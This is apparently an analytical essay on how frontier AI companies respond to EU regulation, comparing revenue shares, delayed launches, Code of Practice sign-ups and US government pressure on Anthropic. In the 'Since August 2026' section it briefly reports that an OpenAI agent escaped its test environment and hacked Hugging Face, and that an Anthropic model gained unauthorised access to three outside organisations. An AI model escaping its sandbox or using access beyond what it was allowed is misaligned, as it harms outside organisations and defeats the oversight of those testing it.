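On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI under the GDPR to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models, did not tell people it was doing so, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within two days. The Garante then published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

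OpenAI gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, wrote a clearer privacy notice, and asked new Italian users for their date of birth. It did not have to retrain any models. A company can make such changes cheaply to a finished product, which helps explain why the matter was over in a month.

Italian revenue can't have been why OpenAI hurried to comply with the Garante's 2023 order. When the regulator fined it €15 million in December 2024, the company complained that this was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which implies sales of about €0.8 million. OpenAI had more to fear from the rest of Europe, where the same law applies. Within two weeks of the 2023 order, Spain's regulator had opened its own inquiry and the EU's data protection authorities had formed a joint task force on ChatGPT. Italy, with about 2% of the world's economy,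 therefore had the leverage of a much larger market.

### A threat that lasted two days

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London on 24 May 2023 that OpenAI would try to follow the AI Act but that "if we can't comply we will cease operating" in the EU. The Act was still a draft, and Altman worried that it might class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk, which would have brought much heavier duties. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, accused the industry of attempting blackmail. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", and in September the company chose Dublin for its EU headquarters.

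The quick retreat suggests that the threat wasn't credible, though a remark at a public event is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done under a law it couldn't follow. Lobbying was also an easier way for OpenAI to get what it wanted. Time magazine reported that June that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk, and the final Act doesn't do so by default. It's hard to say how much of that was due to OpenAI, since other companies and several governments wanted the same thing.

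In February 2022, Meta warned investors that it might be unable to offer Facebook and Instagram in Europe if regulators stopped it from sending Europeans' data to the United States. It then said that it had no wish to leave. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator ordered Meta to stop the transfers and fined it €1.2 billion, but a new data agreement between the EU and the United States solved the problem two months later. Europe supplied about a quarter of Meta's revenue at the time.

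### The models Meta kept back

In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would keep its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The immediate dispute was again about the GDPR. A month earlier, Ireland's regulator had asked Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

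Meta withheld some models from the EU, as it had said it would. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, barred people and companies based in the EU from using its two vision models, though they could still use the text-only ones. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a similar exclusion. Both licences let Europeans use products that others had built on the excluded models, so an American company could sell such a product in Berlin, but a Berlin start-up couldn't build one.

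Meta gave neither exclusion an end date, which makes this the longest refusal by any of the four companies. It was also one of the cheapest, because Meta gives the Llama weights away and lost almost no direct revenue. Even the dispute over training data ended in a compromise. Meta offered Europeans a way to object, a German court declined to stop the training, and Meta began using public posts from adults in the EU in May 2025.

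### Late launches

Google's chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, launched in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in about 180 countries that May, but not in the EU. Ireland's regulator said in June that Google hadn't yet given it a proper privacy assessment. Bard launched in the EU in July with more privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data, and Google agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

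The table lists Bard and other AI products and features that reached the EU late. It also includes Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, because it followed the same pattern.

| Product | Rule at issue | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | GDPR | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Threads (Meta) | Digital Markets Act | July 2023 | December 2023 | 5 months |
| Claude app (Anthropic) | None stated | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
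| Meta AI assistant | GDPR | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| AI Overviews in search (Google) | None stated | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Digital Markets Act | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| Sora video generator (OpenAI) | None stated | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
| AI Mode in search (Google) | None stated | May 2025 | October 2025 | 5 months |
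| Live translation on AirPods (Apple) | Digital Markets Act | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |
| Muse agent (Meta) | None stated | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Siri AI on iPhones (Apple) | Digital Markets Act | Autumn 2026 | Spring 2027 at the earliest | 5 months or more |

The median of the ten delays that have ended is about five months. These are not a random sample of launches, because products that arrive in Europe on time don't make the news. Some of the launches were also partial. Meta AI began in the EU as a text chat without the image features Americans had. Google left France out of the first European launches of AI Overviews and AI Mode; it has long fought publishers there over payment for news.

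Companies have mostly released their main models in the EU on time. OpenAI released GPT-5 there on the same day as in the United States in August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties for models began to apply. The long delays have been to consumer features that are built on a model or connect it to a phone, a search page or a social network. The GDPR or the Digital Markets Act has usually caused these delays.

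Apple's cases show the effect of a rule most clearly. Apple is not a frontier AI company in the sense used here, but it faces the same choice. In June 2026 it announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that the rebuilt Siri would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's software, though Europeans would get it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to open the iPhone's system to rival assistants, and it does not cover the Mac in the same way. Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, describes how by October the new Siri was answering in French on Macs sold in Europe but was still locked on the iPhone, a difference that European demand and language can't explain.

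Apple and the EU blame each other for the delay of the new Siri in Europe (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Apple says regulators turned down every solution it proposed (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026). mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls Apple's argument a pretext, saying that Apple could have launched without some extras, as Google does with Gemini, and that the product probably wasn't finished anyway, since many languages were still missing from the test version. Apple is also holding the new Siri back in China (Chen, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, 2026), though it gives other reasons there (Mitchell, *Siri AI Delayed Indefinitely in the EU for iOS 27*, 2026).

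Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, thinks the company is using the delay of Siri AI in Europe to put pressure on Brussels. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports his estimate that the delay will last at least another five months. Apple's then chief executive, Tim Cook, had already held talks with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, which iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) describes as an attempt to end the standoff. By early November, mobiFlip called the outlook "optimistic".

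### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Code of July 2025 gave every model provider the same choice at about the same time, so it allows a fairer comparison than separate disputes do. The Commission announced 26 first signatories on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. At least five of the original signatories were no longer on the list, none of them a large developer.

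xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, which its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

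| Company | Yearly EU revenue from AI sold directly | Response to the Code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5–9 billion | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | $2.8–4.9 billion | Signed in full |
| Google | $1–5 billion | Signed in full |
| Meta | $0–0.3 billion | Refused |

The companies that sell AI in Europe signed the Code, and Meta, which sells hardly any there, did not. The revenue figures are 2026 estimates and the decisions date from 2025, but the companies' ranking by revenue was surely the same then. The pattern rests on only four companies, and there are other explanations. Meta was giving its models away, so it couldn't easily control what others did with them, and it was already fighting the Commission over its advertising. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe.

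Meta's refusal is also weak evidence of how it treats EU rules in general. In the summer of 2026, it accepted the EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). That code affects what people see on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta earns its European revenue.

### Since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler describes the office's approach before that date as very cooperative. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, describes two tracks of requests.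 One covered the safety of the most advanced models, and the other covered copyright and transparency and was aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary talks or published no summary of their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced more scrutiny that autumn than the other companies. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked further questions in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they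 had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

Neither company appears to have threatened to leave Europe or to have pulled a model from it in response. Companies with billions of dollars of European sales would be expected to act this way, but this isn't a hard test of their willingness to comply. Answering questions is easy, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that misbehaves during testing (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

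Meta brought its Muse agent to the EU 90 days after its US launch. The agent runs on Meta's own model and carries out tasks such as booking appointments and managing email. According to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026), it started in the United States on 8 September 2026, reached Canada soon afterwards and Britain in November, and appeared in EU app stores on 7 December, the day Meta published its official announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026). If Meta sells at most $0.3 billion of AI a year in the EU, as estimated earlier, the delay cost it no more than about $75 million, or less than 0.2% of its yearly EU revenue.

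British users also waited two months, so EU law can't explain the whole delay. Meta did tell the Commission about the launch in advance, as the Commission confirmed on 30 November. On the same day, the Commission said it was ready to accept Meta's commitments in a separate case under the Digital Services Act (Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*). Under these, Meta will make it easier for Europeans to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*).

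### China and Canada

**Google in China.** In January 2010, after an attack on its systems that partly targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google said it would no longer censor its Chinese search results, although Chinese law required it to. In March it redirected Chinese users to its uncensored Hong Kong site, and it never brought the search engine back. Analysts estimated its revenue in China at $250 million to $600 million a year. That was roughly 1 to 2.5% of Google's total 2009 sales of $23.7 billion.

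China's share of Google's revenue at the time understated what the company gave up by leaving, because China already had more internet users than any other country. Google seems to have recognized this later. In 2018 The Intercept revealed that the company was building a censored search engine for China, which Google dropped after its staff protested.

**Apple in China.** Apple stayed and did what the government asked. It removed apps that bypass Chinese internet controls in 2017, moved Chinese customers' cloud data to a state-backed company's data centres in 2018, and took WhatsApp and Threads out of its Chinese app store in 2024. Greater China, which in Apple's accounts includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, supplied 25% of its revenue in 2015 and 15% in 2025. Apple also assembles most of its iPhones in China, so the government can threaten its supply as well as its sales. The EU has no comparable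 hold over any of the four AI companies.

**Meta in Canada.** In June 2023 Canada passed a law requiring the largest platforms to pay publishers for news. That August, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada but kept selling ads there. Canada supplied about $3 billion of Meta's revenue, or 2 to 3%. The government estimated that the law would cost Meta C$62 million a year, around 1.5% of its Canadian sales, so Meta could easily have paid. But Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds, and paying in Canada would have encouraged other countries to demand payment too. Google had also threatened to remove news links, but its search engine would have been worse without them, and it agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

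Facebook had tried the same thing in Australia in February 2021. It blocked news for about a week, and restored it after the government amended its bill. Google closed its news service in Spain, which carried no ads, in December 2014 over a law that required payments to publishers. It reopened the service in 2022 after Spain changed the law.

**Anthropic and Chinese-owned companies.** In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries where it doesn't offer Claude, chiefly China, wherever those companies operate. No foreign regulator had asked for this, and Anthropic cited legal and security risks. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $100–300 million would be 2 to 6% of its annualized revenue at the time, which was just over $5 billion.

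Fast growth made that easier to bear. Anthropic's revenue was rising by about 20% a month, enough to make up a 6% loss in roughly ten days. At the same pace, it would make up the loss of an 11% EU share in less than three weeks. Revenue in every later month would still be lower than if the company had stayed in the EU, but executives and investors who watch the total might hardly notice. Leaving could therefore be easier for a company in 2026 than it will be once growth slows.

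### What the revenue shares show

The next table orders the cases by the market's share of the company's revenue. The third column matters as much as the second, because a company can withdraw one product and keep the rest of its business. Apple's EU share assumes that the EU makes up 60–65% of its "Europe" segment, which also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI's Italian share assumes that its sales in Italy were proportional to the size of the country's economy.

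| Case | Market's share of company revenue | Revenue from what the company withdrew or delayed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, China, 2010 | 1–2.5% | Most of that share | Left |
| Microsoft's Bing search, China | About 1.5% | Nothing withdrawn | Complied with censorship |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | About 2% | All of that share | Complied after four weeks |
| Meta, news in Canada, 2023 | 2–3% | Close to zero | Removed news, kept the rest |
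| Anthropic, Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | 2–6% | All of that share | Stopped selling, by its own choice |
| OpenAI, threat to leave the EU, 2023 | 10–18% (2026 estimate) | Nothing withdrawn | Stayed |
| Meta, multimodal Llama in the EU, 2024 | 15–17% | Close to zero | Withheld with no end date |
| Apple, Apple Intelligence in the EU, 2024 | 16–17% | Close to zero | Delayed five months |
| Apple, China | 15–25% | A few apps | Complied |
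| Google, Bard in the EU, 2023 | 16–20% | Zero | Changed it, launched after four months |

No company in the table left a market that supplied more than 6% of its revenue. What companies held back in larger markets earned them almost nothing at the time. This pattern fits the break-even calculation and suggests that the EU is too big a market for any of the four companies to leave over the present rules, since it supplies at least 8% of each company's revenue.

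The table doesn't establish a threshold of 6% or 10%. It has only five cases above 10%, and one of those is a remark that Altman withdrew two days later. Even if companies facing such a choice left 45% of the time, there would be a 5% chance that all five stayed. Without Altman's remark, the table has no cases between 6% and 15%, a gap that contains all of Anthropic's estimated range and most of OpenAI's.

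A low revenue share doesn't determine whether a company leaves, either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that China supplied about 1.5% of the company's revenue, close to China's share of Google's revenue in 2010, yet Microsoft still runs a censored version of Bing there. Google left after a hack and a long internal argument about censorship, and Anthropic acted out of concern about China's government. Neither was weighing compliance costs against sales. The revenue share at which complying breaks even is also very different for a rule that costs $100 million and a rule that forces a company to weaken its product everywhere, so even many more cases wouldn't produce one threshold for every rule.

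Causation may also run the other way, because a company that expects trouble in a country invests less there, which keeps its revenue share small. Google earned so little in China partly because censorship and a favoured local rival had already made it a poor market.

### Why companies wait more often than they leave

Delaying a launch costs a company much less than leaving the EU. Suppose again that a new model adds 30% to sales, and that Anthropic earns 11% of its revenue in the EU. Launching the model there three months late would cost 7.5% of a year's EU revenue, or about 0.8% of worldwide revenue. Leaving would cost the full 11% in the first year alone, about 13 times as much.

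A delay also doesn't disrupt existing business. A bank that has built Claude into its software can keep using it, and the sales staff in Paris keep their jobs. The company can end a delay at any time, but after an exit it would have to win back customers who had been forced to switch. During a delay, it can also finish its paperwork or see how regulators treat a rival that launched first.

How much a company loses by waiting depends heavily on competition. In 2023, Anthropic could leave Europeans without its app for ten months because it was small and had few European customers to lose. The delay doesn't seem to have done lasting harm, since EMEA was its fastest-growing region by late 2025. A company that did the same today would lose customers to OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which all sell in Europe. That may be why delays have been shorter since the end of 2024. No completed delay since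 then has exceeded five months, except for products that launched elsewhere before that date.

### Two readings of delay

The cases in the table of late launches can support opposite conclusions about the EU's leverage. The hopeful reading is that companies want the European market enough to make changes for it. When delays ended, the companies launched in Europe, often on changed terms. OpenAI built an objection form, Google gave its regulator a requested privacy assessment, and Meta let Europeans opt out of having their data used for training. On this reading, companies that could wait indefinitely would not have made these changes. If the market didn't matter, more products would have stayed out of Europe, as the multimodal Llama models did.

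The 18-month wait for Meta AI is weak evidence that a company loses little by staying away, because that is a long time to go without 450 million people in an industry that moves so quickly. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew about ninefold in a single year. Europeans who miss a product also complain to Brussels, and according to Gurman, Apple is counting on those complaints.

One way to tell the readings apart is by which side made concessions before the launch. The companies did so with ChatGPT in Italy and with Bard, and the government did in Australia. In the dispute over Meta's data transfers, the US and the EU together changed the law. Google never said what it was waiting for with its search features, nor did Anthropic with the Claude app, so nobody outside the companies knows which side made concessions in those cases.

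The answer also differs between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't held back their main models in the EU since the model rules began to apply, so the first reading fits them better. Apple and Meta can wait for better terms because their phones and ads sell whether or not they release their AI products there. If Siri AI reaches European iPhones in the spring with the access for rival assistants that the Commission wants, Apple will have waited half a year without winning a concession. If the Commission settles for less, other companies will see that holding back a product can win concessions.

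## Do government contracts make European customers matter less?

Government contracts are worth far less than European sales. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are worth at most $200 million each, while Anthropic and OpenAI each earn billions of dollars a year in the EU. The US government's other powers matter much more than its contracts. In 2026 it threatened Anthropic with losses about as large as the company's European business, and for almost three weeks it blocked Europeans from using the company's best models.

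One argument for AI companies to put Washington ahead of Europe is growth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon awards contracts to xAI, Google and OpenAI* reports that government and defence are considered a potential growth driver for AI companies. A government can also protect its suppliers by clearing them for secret work, speeding up data centre permits and siding with them against foreign regulators. It can withdraw that protection too, while European customers have nothing similar to offer or take away. So if Washington disliked an EU rule, a company might do better to break the rule and lose some European sales than to lose Washington's protection.

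### What the US government pays

In June 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded OpenAI up to $200 million. A month later it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The four companies compete for individual orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), so each earns only what its orders bring in. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million of OpenAI's award at signing.

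The table makes the generous assumption that the Pentagon pays each ceiling in full within one year. Anthropic's agreement actually ran for two.

| Company | Pentagon ceiling | Worldwide revenue, yearly | Ceiling as a share of revenue | EU revenue from AI sold directly, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | $35.3 billion | 0.6% | $2.8–4.9 billion |
| OpenAI | $200 million | $50 billion | 0.4% | $5–9 billion |
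| Google | $200 million | $479 billion | 0.04% | $1–5 billion |
| Meta | None | $258 billion | 0% | $0–0.3 billion |

Even on that assumption, Pentagon payments would equal at most 7% of Anthropic's EU revenue and 4% of OpenAI's.

Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to offer Claude to all three branches for $1 per agency for the first year. OpenAI had offered the same price days earlier, and Google soon undercut both. The companies were giving up revenue for a chance to sell to the agencies later.

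The ceilings leave out some money. Federal agencies also use Claude through defence contractors and cloud companies, and those sales don't count towards Anthropic's award. OpenAI announced another Pentagon deal in February 2026, and its value doesn't seem to be public. Spending could also grow quickly. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI, most of it for drones and other unmanned vehicles. If four model companies split a tenth of that equally, each would get about $340 million a year, well below what Anthropic or OpenAI earns in the EU.

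### What European governments buy

European governments are also customers, which gives companies a further reason to follow EU rules. Estonia provides ChatGPT to secondary-school students, the European Parliament uses Claude to search its archives, and the German armed forces' IT company chose Google in 2025 for a private cloud. Government buyers rarely publish what they pay. One exception is Britain's Ministry of Defence, which agreed in September 2025 to pay Google £400 million, but that contract is for cloud services and Britain is outside the EU.

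If public bodies accounted for 5 to 10% of Anthropic's EU sales, they would pay it between $140 million and $490 million a year. On that assumption, European governments could already be worth as much to Anthropic as the Pentagon agreement was. Governments can also require suppliers to comply with the AI Act, so a company in open breach would probably lose these customers first. But some governments prefer a local supplier for military work. France's armed forces, for example, have a framework agreement with Mistral.

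### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best test of Washington's influence is a case in which a company refused a government demand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of that case. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

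On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Judge Rita Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the second would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

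The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the Pentagon, resell Claude and supply Anthropic with computing power. Since about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners, Hegseth's ban, taken literally, could have cost it around four times as much revenue as losing the EU.

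The formal designation of 3 March was narrower than the threat, excluding Anthropic only from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. But the wider threat still led one partner to switch to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

Anthropic told the court that the full measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had reason to estimate high, since it was asking the court to stop the measures. But the figure is plausible, and close to what Anthropic probably earned in the EU in the first nine months of 2026, which is about $3.7 billion if the EU's share of its revenue was 11%. The government put at risk many times more revenue than it had ever agreed to pay Anthropic.

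### Where the litigation stands

The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| 26 March | Judge Lin in California suspends the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the first law |
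| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules that all three measures were unlawful |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation under the second law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the first law did not let Hegseth make all defence contractors stop dealing with a company. The evidence against the claimed danger included an email that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment, sent to Amodei the day after the designation. It said the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

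The D.C. Circuit ruled on the second law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read these words as not requiring bad intent, so a supplier's reasons for restricting its product don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion by hostile actors. CCIA, which represents technology companies, including government suppliers, calls the ruling a troubling precedent.

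The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic therefore still stands, but the wider ban does not. After the April ruling, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could still sell to other agencies and that defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work. Michael insisted after the August ruling that the designation remained in force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The rehearing request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

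### Why Anthropic's growth is a weak test

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so a company can lose the Pentagon as a customer and keep growing.

It is harder to say whether a company could survive a ban on doing business with every defence contractor, because Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's ban after 27 days, probably before most customers had time to leave. The dispute also still worries investors. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists its conflict with the administration among the risks in its stock-market filing.

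### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The two share an underlying model, but Fable is for the general public, while Mythos is for selected users and has some safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials knew of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the flaws found that way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

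Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, evidently because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises other developers to consider whether they need such checks. This is Bradford's non-divisibility applied to an American rule, since Anthropic couldn't restrict foreign users without restricting everyone. Because American customers lost access too, the block probably lowered Europe's share of revenue less than the German news item suggested.

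On 26 June the US government let Anthropic release Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

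Anthropic argued with the Pentagon for months over contract terms and then refused them. It also disagreed with the Commerce Department's export order, but obeyed it at once. A company can refuse a customer's terms and lose the sale, but breaking an export order can be a crime.

The order also exposes a weakness in the EU's leverage, because Washington can cut a company off from its European customers whether or not the company follows European rules. So far the loss has been small. Even if the US government blocked all of Anthropic's EU sales for 18 days every year, the company would lose about 5% of its EU revenue, or roughly 0.5% of its worldwide revenue. But a company that feared a long or permanent block would have much less reason to invest in European compliance.

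### Which powers could lead a company to resist EU rules?

Washington's powers over a company can make it resist EU rules only if Washington wants it to, or if the company cannot obey both governments. So far, Washington has used most of the powers in the table for purposes unrelated to Europe.

| US government power | Use so far | Could it lead a company to resist EU rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying models | Ceilings of $200 million per company | Unlikely, because the sums are too small |
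| Excluding a supplier from Pentagon work | Anthropic, since March 2026 | Possibly, if an EU rule limited a model the Pentagon uses |
| Barring contractors from dealing with a company | Anthropic, for 27 days | Yes, though a court found it unlawful |
| Controlling exports | Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, because the company could not legally obey both sides |
| Testing models before release | Voluntary, since June 2026 | Unlikely |
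| Granting permits for data centres and power | Faster permits for the whole industry | Possibly, if officials made them a reward for loyalty |
| Diplomatic backing | Trade pressure on the EU | Yes, because it makes a fine less likely |

Export controls could cause the sharpest conflict, because the European Commission can now demand access to models for evaluation. Its officials and most of the outside experts it would use are foreign nationals. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, a company would have to break American law by giving them access or risk an EU fine by refusing. The conflict didn't arise in June because the Commission's power began a month after the controls ended.

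The September ruling could cause a milder conflict. Suppose the Commission asked a company to reduce a dangerous capability in the model itself, and the Pentagon used the same model. If a supplier's reasons don't matter, a duty under European law would be no defence against a supply-chain designation. The company would have a reason to resist the Commission, but keeping its military models separate would be easier and could satisfy both governments at an extra cost. Anthropic already makes separate models for national security users, called Claude Gov, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for defence.

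Diplomatic backing works by lowering a company's estimate of the risk of being fined. A rule that cost Anthropic 2% of its worldwide revenue would be worth obeying only if the chance of the largest fine was at least 38%. If Anthropic believed that American pressure had cut that chance from 40% to 20%, breaking the rule would become cheaper than obeying it, even if the company had no government contracts.

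US pre-release testing may even make EU rules easier to follow. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. If a company has to wait for the US government, it can finish its European paperwork in the same weeks, so the EU rules add no delay.

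### Whether any company has resisted

No frontier AI company appears to have broken the AI Act's model rules because Washington wanted it to, though such pressure could easily stay private. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the companies had to decide within weeks whether to sign the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, and xAI signed one chapter. This is only weak evidence that government contracts don't make companies less willing to follow EU rules, because the Pentagon had no evident interest in the Code.

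Meta's refusal to sign the Code is the closest case. Three months earlier, the US mission to the EU had urged the Commission to drop the draft, so Meta was siding with its own government. But Meta held none of the four Pentagon awards, had its own objections to the Code and broke no rule by refusing. American support may have made the decision easier, but it is hard to see how government revenue could have caused it.

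## Do compute deals and investor money make European customers matter less?

Long-term computing contracts make European customers matter more to Anthropic and OpenAI, because the bills stay the same when sales fall. Investors' money makes those customers matter a little less. A shortage of computing capacity could weaken the EU's leverage far more than investors' money does. If Anthropic could sell other customers the capacity that now serves Europeans, at prices 10% lower, leaving the EU would cost it about $0.75 billion a year instead of $3.7 billion.

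### Two opposite arguments

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised about $117 billion after fees when it listed its shares in November 2026. At the third quarter's pace, its EU revenue is about $7.5 billion a year, so it raised as much in one week as it would earn from the EU in nearly 16 years. A company that can raise this much might reasonably accept losing a tenth of its customers over a rule it dislikes.

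The opposite argument is that compute deals make customers matter more. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic orders computing years ahead and often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, so on this view it can't give up a tenth of its customers.

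### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, came to $900.9 billion in its filing of 10 November, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and expects a total of $451.6 billion to fall due by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $67.8 billion a year in the third quarter. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the bills average about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times that revenue.

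*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms of the three largest cloud contracts. The SpaceX terms in the table come from SpaceX's own filing, which Willison (2026) quotes.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Can Anthropic stop paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | No. If it spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference |
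| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for blocks of capacity it hasn't delivered |
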